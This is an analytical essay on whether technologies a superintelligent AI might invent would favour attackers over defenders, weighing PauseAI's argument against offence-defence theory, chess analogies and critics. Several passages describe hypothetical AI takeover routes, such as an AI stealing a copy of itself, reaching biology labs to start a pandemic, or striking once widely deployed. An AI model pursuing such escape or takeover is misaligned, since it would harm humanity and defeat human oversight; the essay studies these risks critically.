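# The offence-defence balance of technologies a superintelligent AI might invent

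## The argument and its terms

The offence-defence balance compares how much an attacker must spend to succeed with how much a defender must spend to stop the attack. Political scientists developed the idea for wars between states, and people who study the risks of artificial intelligence have since applied it to software attacks and engineered diseases. Some of them also apply it to whatever a superintelligence might invent. A superintelligence would be an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, including invention. Nobody can list its inventions in advance, and some people who warn about superintelligence think this alone puts defenders at a disadvantage.

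A compact statement of that view appears in PauseAI's *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, a web page from a group that campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI supposes that an AI far smarter than people might use its better grasp of reality to create new technologies. It offers two guesses: tiny robots that turn all matter into copies of themselves, and small machines that influence human brains. But nobody can really predict what the technology would be, PauseAI goes on, because anyone who could would have to be at least as smart as the AI. We have "no idea what's coming" and no idea how to defend against it, so we are at a disadvantage. The passage is one short paragraph long. Set out in steps, with the policy conclusion that PauseAI draws at the foot of the page, the unknown-technology argument runs as follows:

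1. A superintelligence could create new technologies.
2. People cannot predict which ones, because they are less intelligent than it is.
3. So people will have no defence ready.
4. So people are at a disadvantage.
5. So nobody should build a superintelligence.

Step 5 rests on more than step 4. PauseAI draws its conclusion from cyberattacks, biological weapons and unknown technology, so a reader could reject the unknown-technology argument and still agree that nobody should build superintelligent AI.

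Step 1 is a stronger claim than it looks, because "create" includes having the idea, finding out whether it works, and manufacturing enough of the result to matter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues in detail that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Even on that forecast, mathematics, computer science and anything that can be simulated would speed up much more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. For example, a superintelligence with a design for a brain-influencing machine would still have to find out how the machine affects a brain.

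PauseAI reaches its other verdicts quite differently. It thinks attackers have the edge in software because they need to find only one flaw while defenders must find all of them, and because a repair can take months to reach every user. In biology it points out that a virus copies itself, whereas people have to make and distribute a vaccine. For fake images and video it thinks digital signatures could tip the balance towards defence. These are claims about mechanisms, and one can check them. If software makers learned to deliver repairs within hours, the verdict on cyberattacks would have to soften. The verdict on unknown technology rests on ignorance alone, so there is no comparable fact to go and check. Whether ignorance can carry that weight is disputed, and the trouble lies mostly between steps 3 and 4. (There is a neighbouring argument, that a much smarter opponent wins even if nobody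 can say by what move, which relies on the gap in ability and would need separate treatment.)

### What the balance measures

Suppose a hospital group spends $1 million protecting its computers, and a criminal gang would have to spend $3 million to break in. The balance is 3:1, which favours the defender. Then an AI system finds a new way in. The gang can use it for $200,000, but the hospitals would have to spend $2 million to block it. For that method the balance is 1:10, which favours the attacker.

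Who wins depends on each side's budget as well as the ratio. If 3:1 still holds when both sides spend more, a gang with $10 million can beat hospitals that can raise only $2 million, because it needs only $6 million. (The ratio may well not hold. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, presents models in which extra investment by both sides favours attackers at low levels of spending and defenders at high ones.) So "we're at a disadvantage" could mean that the new technology is cheaper to attack with than to defend against, or that the opponent is richer or cleverer than we are, whatever the technology. PauseAI presents the claim as one about the offence-defence balance, which suggests the first meaning, but the only reason it gives is that the AI would be smarter than us, which fits the second better.

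The offence-defence balance is a measure from the study of war. In a 1978 article on how states that want only to be safe end up frightening each other, the political scientist Robert Jervis asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces for attack. He treated this as separate from whether a state is better off striking first with the forces it already has. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argued that war is far more likely when conquest is easy, though he thought offence has the advantage less often than people believe. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, answered critics who said the theory had no agreed definition of the balance and no way to measure it. They defined it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs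 to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

Applying that definition to AI means replacing "take territory" with some other aim, since a superintelligence may have no use for territory. The ratio changes with the aim. An essay on the blog The Course Correct argues that there is no single offence-defence balance, using an example in which the invader, Countryland, and its weapons stay the same. To seize half of mountainous Nationplace, Countryland has to spend three times what Nationplace spends on defence, so the balance is 3:1. If Countryland wants the whole country, the balance falls to 1:1, because Nationplace has too few people to cover all of its ground. If Countryland instead attacks Stateground, which has long, exposed coasts, the balance is 1:2, which favours the attacker.

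Case studies also find that the balance depends on circumstances. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton analysed the costs and benefits of Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged uranium enrichment in Iran. She concluded that any measurement has to count an operation's value to each side as well as its cost, and that the skill of the organisations involved affects the balance considerably. She also found that attackers lose some of their advantage when they target physical equipment rather than information, which matters for any forecast in which an AI has to act on the world through machines. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda apply indicators from Glaser and Kaufmann to drones in the Taiwan Strait. They conclude that drones can help Taiwan defend itself, provided that it buys them at a sensible price, can keep producing them under pressure, and adapts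 its military doctrine.

The idea can still be useful, but a claim about the balance is incomplete until someone has said who is attacking, who is defending and what the attacker wants. "Unknown technology favours offence" leaves all three open. People also misjudge the balance for weapons they already own. Before 1914 most European governments expected a short war that would reward whoever attacked, but trenches and machine guns stopped the attackers.

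### Who is attacking whom

Warnings about AI inventions involve at least three contests that are easily confused. In his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND lists them separately as "wonder weapons", non-experts who gain the ability to make weapons of mass destruction, and artificial entities with agency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise separates takeover by an AI, takeover by the humans who control one, and new destructive technologies.

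PauseAI's passage on unknown technology concerns a conflict in which a superintelligence invents technologies and humans, who are assumed to be less intelligent, defend against them. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a forum post responding to an essay by Maxwell Tabarrok, says that a crux in the wider debate is whether a hostile AI could defeat all humans by inventing things, because how pessimistic to be about such an AI depends partly on the answer.

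PauseAI's examples from software and biology mostly concern a different case, in which people use AI-made weapons against other people. It mentions students who got a chatbot to produce the steps for creating a pandemic, and says that by far most people who look for software flaws work on defence. In this case the defenders can have AI too, perhaps better AI than the attackers, so the reason given for step 2 no longer applies. If prediction takes a mind at least as smart as the inventor, a defender with an equally capable AI has one. The defender could still lose, since a pandemic may be easier to start than to stop however clever both sides are. But the disadvantage would then come from the mechanism of the attack, which someone would have to identify.

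The remaining contest is between rival states that both have advanced AI. The Washington Times (2025) reported Mitre's warning about the "sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon", and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on how competition between the United States and China might affect international security. An unforeseen weapon is a serious worry here too, but the two sides are roughly equal in intelligence, so surprise would come from secrecy and lead time. Lead time is the interval between one side having a technology and the other side having it or a counter to it, and a lead of three years poses a very different problem from a lead of three weeks.

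Either state in this contest might strike first, so it is also unclear which one is the defender. This gives two balances, one for each direction of attack, which The Course Correct combines using a method from Glaser and Kaufmann. Countryland needs $3 of attack for every $1 of Nationplace's defence. Nationplace has built its army for attack, and when it attacks, Countryland needs $6 of defence for every $1 Nationplace spends. Multiplying the two ratios gives 3:1 × 1:6 = 1:2, which favours offence. Matching a dollar of Nationplace's spending costs Countryland twice as much in defence as in attack, so Countryland has a reason to strike first even though attack is expensive for it.

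Better defences do not always help, because a defence against one opponent can make another more dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Countryland fortifies its borders until defending costs it no more than attacking costs Nationplace. The combined figure with Nationplace improves to 3:1. But Stateground has a secret stock of biological weapons, which it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back across the border, and Countryland's fortifications remove that fear. If the combined balance between those two countries is now 1:50, the geometric mean of the two conflicts is √(3 × 0.02), or roughly 1:4. The Course Correct acknowledges that nobody has settled how to average conflicts like this.

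The same weapon can therefore have a different balance in each contest, even if its laboratory costs are fixed. A state that released an engineered virus would have to fear infections among its own population and retaliation from its rival. A small group intent on mass killing might fear neither, but it would face governments that can outspend it many thousands of times over. A superintelligence cannot catch the disease, but it might depend on people to run its power stations. Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a balance that depends on more than costs. No country can reliably shoot down a large nuclear attack, and the threat of retaliation has protected the nuclear powers from one another. That threat works on an opponent that can be identified and has something to lose, which probably describes a rival state but may not describe a superintelligence.

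*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) treats society as a whole as the party that an AI system affects, rather than dividing it into attackers and defenders, on the grounds that a released system affects everyone. This suits the paper's purpose of listing the factors that make harmful or protective uses spread. The paper also finds that one system can favour offence in one field and defence in another. Its approach suits the unknown-technology argument less well, because that argument depends heavily on whether the defender has an AI of its own.

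### Three grades of unknown

In this argument, "unknown" is as imprecise as "disadvantage". It covers at least three situations, and the names for them below are not standard.

An *unknown instance* is a new attack of a familiar kind. The usual example is a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers can use before the maker knows of it or has a fix. People who run large networks cannot name next year's zero-days, but they know that there will be some and roughly what an intruder could do with one, so they can set aside money and staff.

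An *unbuilt technology* is one that somebody has specified well enough to analyse but nobody has made. PauseAI's self-replicating robots are an example, at least in the versions that engineers have worked out in some detail. Such a machine would need energy and raw materials and would give off heat, so even before one exists, people can do calculations about it and about how to stop it.

An *unconceived technology* is one that nobody has described, perhaps because it rests on facts that nobody knows. Nobody can give a current example, so examples have to come from the past. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* counts the atomic bomb among the inventions of the century after 1925. In 1925 physicists had discovered neither nuclear fission nor the neutron, and nobody had described the chain reaction behind the bomb. H. G. Wells had put "atomic bombs" into a novel in 1914, but they ran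 on an element he had made up, so readers had a name and an effect but no physics they could use to calculate how such a weapon would work.

PauseAI's page describes the effect of small machines that influence brains but gives no mechanism. They fall somewhere between unbuilt and unconceived, depending on how much of the mechanism laboratory work can fill in. People have already thought of both of PauseAI's examples, but its conclusion is about things nobody has thought of, so evidence about the examples does not automatically apply to it. The same limit applies to evidence from software. Decades of experience with zero-days are direct evidence about software flaws that have not yet been found. They are evidence about something as new as fission was in 1925 only if whatever limits the damage from a new software flaw would also limit the damage from that, and it is hard to see how anyone could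 assume so without an argument.

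## Predicting who wins without predicting how

Chess provides the best support for the unknown-technology argument. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, made moves that its programmers could not foresee. Anyone who could foresee them all could have played as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Yet the programmers had good reason to expect it to win. According to *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), the stronger we think a chess program is, the surer we are of the result and the less sure we are of its next move.

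The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with artificially raised intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected it with the words "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to help locate the source of confidence about the result. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5%. Now replace Deep Blue with RandomBlue, a program that picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that it has found something you missed and that your position is worse than you believed, whereas if RandomBlue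 does so, you conclude that it has blundered.

You expect to lose to Deep Blue because you believe it is better than you at choosing moves that lead to wins. Your ignorance of its moves cannot be the reason, because you are just as ignorant of RandomBlue's. This partly helps PauseAI, since people can expect to lose to a superintelligence without naming what it would invent. But having "no idea what's coming" gives them very little reason to expect defeat. That expectation rests almost entirely on the gap in ability, and someone has to show that the gap would decide a real conflict as it decides a chess game.

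Arbital also argues that people can know something about minds smarter than their own. If we found a well-designed alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables carried power, even without knowing what the machine was for. Similarly, defenders who could not guess a superintelligence's designs might still guess that it would need electricity, raw materials and somewhere to work.

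### Methods nobody would recognise

Arbital calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if we cannot imagine all the things it might do. Whether an agent is uncontainable also depends on the setting. A novice cannot imagine every move a strong chess program might make but, according to Arbital, can be quite sure that the program won't reach out and knock the board over. In tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, because people can play that game perfectly too. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that the computer running the game is a physical object in a complicated world, so the contest is not limited to tic-tac-toe if the AI can turn some of the computer's transistors into a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

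An AI doesn't need superior intelligence to surprise people, either. It can be less competent than a person overall and still be unpredictable if it searches among options people rarely consider. According to Arbital, this is probably true of the algorithms in most anecdotes about surprising behaviour.

Strong uncontainability is an agent's ability to win by methods we would not recognise as workable even if shown them in advance. Arbital's example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand a proposal to run river water over nearby surfaces. But if you showed them only a sketch of an air conditioner, with no explanation or demonstration, they would have no reason to think it would cool anything. They don't know how a gas's pressure relates to its temperature, or that electricity can drive a compressor. Being cleverer would not directly fix this, because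 they would still lack those facts.

The three grades of unknown differ in how well people can understand them from a description. An engineer who is shown a new software flaw can usually see why it works. People can also assess self-replicating machines from a description, at least in part. Strong uncontainability applies to unconceived technology. A physicist in 1925 who saw a drawing of two lumps of uranium about to collide would not have recognised it as a bomb that could destroy a city. If a superintelligence had options like that, leaked plans, inspections and expert review would help defenders much less than they usually do.

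There are two arguments that a superintelligent AI would have options that people cannot foresee. The first is that some rich domains are only partly understood. Human psychology is the usual example, since people keep discovering odd ways to influence one another. The second is an induction from history. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated the twentieth, although they had the same kind of brain as people do now, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to have found all the laws that matter.

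Some domains, though, look well understood. Chemists know the rules of chemical reactions precisely and how those rules follow from the behaviour of molecules, so they can say that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The absence of visible alien civilisations is also weak evidence against undiscovered physics that would allow faster-than-light travel, because such travel would make it harder to explain why no aliens have arrived.

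Neither of these limits would reassure a defender much. The empty sky is evidence about inventions that let a civilisation spread between stars, but a weapon only has to work on one planet. The chemistry argument is better, but it rules out only particular feats and leaves open what someone could do within the rules, just as a chess novice can know all the rules and still not foresee how a stronger player will win. Well-understood chemistry would help defenders check a design for a new chemical weapon if they obtained one, because they could probably work out whether it would function. The historical argument is also incomplete. Getting from cooling with river water to air conditioning took ten centuries of making instruments and running experiments, which shows that there were important facts left to find in the year 1000, but not how fast a very intelligent agent could have found them.

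A human author can't give an example of a strategy that is beyond human understanding, as Conitzer points out in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, so he uses an analogy in which ants have somehow got humans to serve them. The humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on farms, release them beside the colonies and kill them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they have no concept of a farm. Conitzer considers what would follow if the gap in intelligence were as large as the one between people and ants, but he suspects that many researchers who talk about superintelligence have something less extreme in mind. The analogy is less informative when the gap is smaller. Unlike ants, people can write down theories, build instruments and ask for explanations.

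### From the chessboard to a war

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, rely on the chess inference in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare a superintelligence to Stockfish, a chess engine that will beat any human, though nobody can predict its moves. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that they separate "hard calls" from "easy calls". They think it is hard to predict which strategy an AI would use against humanity and which technologies it would invent, but easy to predict that it would win.

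Their best-known comparison, reported by Kraus (2025) in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, likens humanity in such a fight to "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern army. One reason they give is that an AI could use science people do not yet have. They also expect it to think thousands of times faster than people, remember more and copy itself within minutes.

Cavalry from 1825 would certainly lose to a modern army. But this comparison assumes the army already has its tanks, fuel and trained crews, and the dispute is about the earlier stage of acquiring them. The cavalry could quickly capture a modern artillery officer who arrived alone in 1825 with all her knowledge but no equipment. If she had ten years and the support of a government with ironworks, she would be a serious threat to them. An AI's position at the start of a conflict could resemble either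 of hers, depending on what it already controlled.

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the book's companion website, describes what tiny self-replicating machines might do, then says that this guess "isn't critical" to the book's argument. On this view, humanity would lose even in a world without such technology, though an overwhelming technological advantage is also likely. The fictional takeover in the book fits this reasonably well. In Kraus's retelling, the AI first steals a copy of itself, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic, and only later invents microscopic factories. Proving those factories impossible would rule out the late part of the story but not the pandemic.

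Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the magazine Reason, objects that this merges understanding with acting. If superintelligence includes the ability to steer events, the claim that a superintelligence would get its way is true by definition. People can judge which chess program is stronger from the results of past games, but no superintelligence has a record of past conflicts. If the definition covers only intellectual tasks, including invention, whether a superintelligence would win remains an open question.

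Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, lists several features of chess that make it a poor guide. Both players start with equal material, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. Both see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead.

Equal material seems the most important of these. A player with only a king cannot checkmate anyone, however well they play, so there must be some handicap at which the best possible player stops winning. Skill can make up for some missing material, in chess and elsewhere, but nobody knows how much it could make up for in a war between people and an AI. Lee expects a hostile AI to start with a massive material disadvantage against governments and large companies. He also points out that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win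 the Second World War but acquired little political power, because turning their ideas into bombs or decoded messages took resources that governments controlled. One could object that Fermi and Turing weren't trying to seize power, but they still depended on those resources to put their ideas to use.

Participants in a real conflict also lack full information, and sometimes no amount of intelligence can supply it. AI Impacts, a research group, illustrates this with a pinball bouncing between disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about 5, so 12 bounces multiply it by roughly 240 million. An initial error the width of an atom grows to the width of a disk, so a superintelligence could predict the thirteenth bounce no better than a child could.

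This limits prediction more than it limits control. A commenter on Understanding AI, quoting the essayist Gwern, gives the example of an experimental fusion reactor, where the hot gas is chaotic but engineers confine it by measuring and correcting it very quickly. An AI that reacted faster than its opponents might likewise not need long-range forecasts. But the reactor already has magnets around the gas to confine it, and an AI would need something equivalent in whatever it was trying to control.

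The real world has no rulebook, which supports both sides of the argument. Lee is right that a messy world makes it harder to plan many steps ahead. Arbital is also right that a richer setting contains more options that the weaker side has not considered, such as paying a bystander to punch the opponent, which no board game allows.

Conflicts between species don't settle whether the more intelligent side will win. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, mocks the idea, citing among other examples Australia's attempt in the 1930s to cull emus with soldiers and machine guns. The birds scattered, and the soldiers gave up. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the example of orangutans, which are losing their forests to people who mostly wish them no harm. Australia wanted to protect some crops at a modest cost, and it stopped when the cost seemed unreasonable.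 People clearing forest have much more to gain and meet no resistance. Humans are the more intelligent side in both cases, so the difference in outcome must come from something else, such as what the stronger side wants and how much it will spend.

### How far thought can replace experiment

The most serious objection to applying the chess analogy to technology is that a chess program can work out its moves by calculation alone, while an inventor has to find out how the world behaves. Kevin Kelly, who writes about technology, calls the belief that thinking is enough "thinkism". On his blog, The Technium, he argues that nobody could learn how a cell ages by reading and thinking about all the literature, and that no AI could think about past nuclear experiments and produce working fusion in a day. Kelly (2017) makes the general claim that intelligence is only one factor in progress.

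Cegłowski adds that much of what we call intelligence is spread across a civilisation. If you stranded Intel's best chip designers on a desert island, he says, it would be centuries before they could make microchips again. They would still know how a chip works, but they would have no pure silicon, no machine tools and nobody to make either. The example applies well to an AI that starts with nothing. An AI with money and an internet connection would be much better off than the designers, because it could place orders with existing factories.

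Lee's version of the objection is that two of the book's claims conflict. Yudkowsky and Soares say of evolution that "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are", yet their best wild guess is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to learn to design new forms of life. If living things are that unpredictable, Lee asks, how could anyone design them without a long series of trials? A partial answer is that an engineer doesn't have to predict every possible organism. The engineer can avoid unpredictable designs and needs only one that behaves predictably, but someone still has to find out which designs are predictable.

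The authors' reply is on another page of the companion website, *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, and it begins with a concession. Suppose a shopping trip takes three hours, of which two go on riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast cuts the riding to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip takes 72 minutes. It is 2.5 times as fast, not ten. In general, if a fraction *f* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, then

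overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Here *f* is two-thirds. Even a car 10,000 times as fast as the horse would make the trip only about three times as fast.

The same calculation applies to inventions. Suppose a project would take human scientists five years of thought and five years of waiting for tests. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster, the paper's figure, would do the thinking in under five hours, but the tests would still take five years. Faster thought doesn't shorten the tests by itself, so to finish in a month the AI would have to cut testing time about sixtyfold by needing fewer tests or finding quicker ones.

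Yudkowsky and Soares think that old observations sometimes already contain the answer, so better thinking can make a test unnecessary. They think an AI could also replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones run in parallel, or combine several tests and untangle the results afterwards. It could ask a laboratory for a single bacterium that makes every drug it wants to try, instead of ordering the drugs one by one. It could also skip a test by building a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true.

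These are real techniques, and human scientists use several of them. The historical examples show that they help, but not that they help sixtyfold. One example is the Human Genome Project, which planners expected to take fifteen years and $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and most of the mapping happened in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. That acceleration was striking, but it came after about eleven years of work, some of which went into learning how to do it faster. Nobody knows how many of those years a superintelligence could have skipped.

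Einstein's general theory of relativity is a better example of thought replacing an experiment. Astronomers tested it against new data during the eclipse of 1919, but a careful reader could have trusted it earlier, because it correctly gave a slow shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. That reader would still have relied on measurements astronomers had already made with telescopes. Thought can replace an experiment when somebody has already collected the right data, which is plausible for planets but much less so for the effects of a device that nobody has made.

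Yudkowsky has made a bolder claim about relativity. A comment on Understanding AI's review quotes him as writing in 2008 that a superintelligence watching a falling apple by webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. But he says only that it would be one hypothesis among others, and scientists use experiments to choose between hypotheses.

The companion website also cites space probes as evidence that thought can replace testing. Experiments in space are expensive, so engineers spend a long time getting a probe right before launch, whereas programmers release unfinished software and repair it later. Kraus reports that the book uses probes for nearly the opposite purpose, to show how hard it is to align a superintelligence, because a defect may be discovered only when the probe is far from Earth. The two uses are consistent if the AI is a far better engineer than any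 human. But then the claim that thought can replace testing depends on how much better the AI is, and the probes are no evidence for it.

Kraus takes a middle position. He accepts that the authors' techniques could produce very large speed-ups, but he still doubts that microscopic self-replicating factories would be easy to develop, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman. The authors' best guess is that inventing such things is mostly a matter of thinking and that testing would not have to take very long. How long testing takes matters a great deal to defenders, because an AI needs laboratories and deliveries for testing, which people might notice, and because testing uses up part of whatever lead time the AI has.

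Recent evidence comes mostly from research on AI itself. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic notes in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), an issue of his newsletter, that AI systems can now work independently for much longer than before. Many of an AI researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, take a person a few hours, and according to Clark, current systems can do work of that length. This supports the claim that AI can take over much of the labour of research. It is weaker support for the claim that thought replaces experiment, because the AI in Clark's examples still launches experiments, and a person or program still has to wait for the results.

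Even in AI research, where an experiment is a program running on a computer, people disagree about how much waiting for experiments matters. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out the sceptic's case that progress in machine learning depends on experiments, experiments use computing power, and past a certain point having more AI researchers to write code doesn't help. But it concludes that there is a good chance that shortages of computing power would not slow a rapid self-improvement of AI software until its late stages, because thought can replace computing power more easily in AI research than economists' estimates from other fields would suggest. If that is right, there is reason to expect AI software to improve quickly, but not to assume that laboratory biology or the manufacture of new machines would speed up as much.

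## Whether ignorance of the threat is a disadvantage

PauseAI's argument starts from the defenders' ignorance of what is coming. But someone who cannot name the weapons of 2060 also cannot name the defences of that year or say which imaginable weapons are physically possible. In 1925 nobody had described the fission bomb or public-key cryptography, which now lets strangers exchange secret messages over lines that anyone can tap.

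Suppose people know only that ten unforeseen inventions are coming, and that each is as likely to help defenders as attackers. They should expect about five to help each side. Their ignorance widens the range of possible outcomes, but it doesn't make the average outcome better for attackers.

The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), describes making a similar mistake. He grew up in the 1980s worrying about the ozone hole, acid rain and overpopulation, and later noticed that many of the direst predictions had not come true. He concluded that pessimists easily confuse "I don't know of a solution" with "there is no solution". Few people foresaw that urbanisation, birth control and better ways of producing and distributing food would mostly defuse the threat of overpopulation. These examples are of limited use because nobody was trying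 to defeat the solutions, as an intelligent opponent would.

Nielsen himself thinks the danger from superintelligence is serious. In *ASI existential risk* (2025) he points out that simple offensive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, can be very hard to defend against, and that "there is no intrinsic requirement for symmetry". This is compatible with the objection, because people can be equally ignorant of future weapons and future defences even if the weapons are much stronger. But anyone who claims that the weapons are stronger needs a reason other than this ignorance.

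### What would restore the asymmetry

PauseAI could repair the argument by adding something people do know about attackers. Four additions seem worth testing, and how much each helps depends on who is fighting whom.

An attacker chooses when and how to attack. The size of this advantage depends on how many weaknesses there are and how each side looks for them. The forum post *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) describes two ways an AI might use this choice. It could wait until people had built it into many of their systems and then strike everywhere at once, or it could attack existing weaknesses before anyone had deployed it. Defenders would have to prepare for both. They would also have to obey the law, which a hostile AI could ignore, and a defeat in one field, such as biology, could bring down their defences in all the others.

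The argument that ignorance of the threat puts defenders at a disadvantage is strongest when a superintelligence is attacking people, and it also applies when small groups attack governments. Between rival states, neither side gains a permanent advantage, since either can attack. The argument also assumes that the attacker has several workable methods, but not knowing what those methods are doesn't show that they exist. Defenders also have choices, since until a superintelligence exists, people decide when to build it and which laboratories and computers it can reach.

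Once an AI has invented a weapon, only the defenders are ignorant of it. This is the most direct answer to the symmetry objection, which treats both sides as equally ignorant. Still, inventors can be wrong about what they have made. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American bomb test in 1954. Its designers calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, because they assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute. The other kind contributed too, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. An attacker whose weapon rests on new science may need tests to avoid such errors, and defenders might notice the tests.

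Weapons secrets also tend not to last. The Soviet Union exploded its own atomic bomb four years after the United States used one, and Bostrom reports that it would have needed only another year or two without its spies. Sometimes a hint is enough for someone else to work out a design. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Nielsen describes how Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, told a writer that there was a way to make a crude bomb so simple that he didn't want to describe it. A physicist who read the interview then worked out a design. For rival states, then, knowing about a weapon first mostly gives a temporary lead. That lead is shorter still when the attackers are people and the defenders have an equally good AI, which can search for the same weapons. A superintelligence with strong uncontainability could keep its advantage much longer, because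 people might not understand the weapon even after seeing its plans.

A defence may also be useless unless it is in place before the attack. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, worries that AI could speed up the discovery of threats while society still responds at the pace of its institutions. *My response to AI 2027* (2025), an essay replying to a forecast of rapid AI progress, accepts that institutions are slow today but objects to assuming that only attackers will speed up. It argues that if the world's strongest AI could turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fit sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings by then.

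That is a fair demand for consistency, and it removes much of the problem when defenders have strong AI. But the second-strongest AI has to be on the defenders' side, and even then its owners may need building permits that an attacker can do without. The worry remains where people face a superintelligence with no comparable AI of their own. Still, defenders don't always have to know the attack in advance. As Nielsen notes, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety by 2014, and fire codes protect a building without anyone predicting where the next fire will start. Fire codes work because fires have a lot in common, which may not be true of weapons that nobody has conceived.

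Finally, a single failure may be irreversible. Good and bad surprises then don't cancel out, even if the ignorance is symmetric, because five helpful inventions do not make up for one that kills everybody. If each invention had a 1% chance of being fatal, the chance of surviving a hundred of them would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. This assumes that the risk stays at 1% however many protective inventions have accumulated, which is the point in dispute.

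Whether one failure of defence would be catastrophic depends on the weapon as well as the attacker. Bostrom imagines that a team of five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb with a year's work. Most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions after one release, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed. The risk of irreversible failure can restrain attackers too. A state that fails might face retaliation, and a superintelligence might be switched off, so either would want to be quite sure of winning before it attacked.

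### Could anything refute the argument?

A critic might also complain that no evidence could count against the unknown-technology argument, because the reply to any good defence is always that the AI would invent something else. The argument also seems to rule out far too much, including quantum mechanics. In 1925 people had no idea what quantum mechanics would lead to, and it helped to produce semiconductors and much of modern medicine as well as nuclear weapons. Nielsen acknowledges that some people would give up all of it to be rid of the bomb, but that view is far from common.

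Some of the difficulty comes from the subject. Nielsen lists three "persuasion paradoxes" that get in the way of a convincing case for the danger:

- A detailed, workable route to extinction would be persuasive, but publishing it would help somebody follow it.
- A strong enough argument would lead people to avert the disaster, so the prediction would fail.
- Any route that people can describe in detail does not need superhuman intelligence to find.

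Nielsen points out that these obstacles exist whether the worry is well founded or "total baloney", so the lack of a concrete scenario is weak evidence for either side. But a forecast would be wrong if it required something no superintelligence could do. Nielsen's examples include breaking the laws of physics and writing a procedure that decides, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running.

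People who accept the unknown-technology argument have a good reply to the charge that it condemns every past invention. Those inventions did not come from an adversary more capable than the people who had to live with them. Similarly, as far as Bostrom can tell, some civilisations have been destroyed by inventions made elsewhere, but none by their own. His examples include the ships and weapons that Europeans brought to the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. These cases are imperfect, since imported disease did much of the killing, but they are closer to an attack by a superintelligence than to the invention of the transistor.

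The record of survival so far is also biased. A commenter on Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *The offense defense balance rarely changes* points out that people looking back over 600 years of good records will never find that civilisation collapsed and the records stopped. The comments suggest invasive species, new diseases and the ancient rise of oxygen in the atmosphere as better models, but those examples are biased too, because people remember the invaders that succeeded.

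The reply about a more capable adversary works, but it changes the argument. The argument now depends on the gap in ability, as in the chess inference, and ignorance of the threat adds little. Repeated cases of weaker defenders holding off more capable attackers would count against this version. It also doesn't apply to rival states, or to people who use AI-made weapons against other people who have AI of their own.

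### The vulnerable world hypothesis

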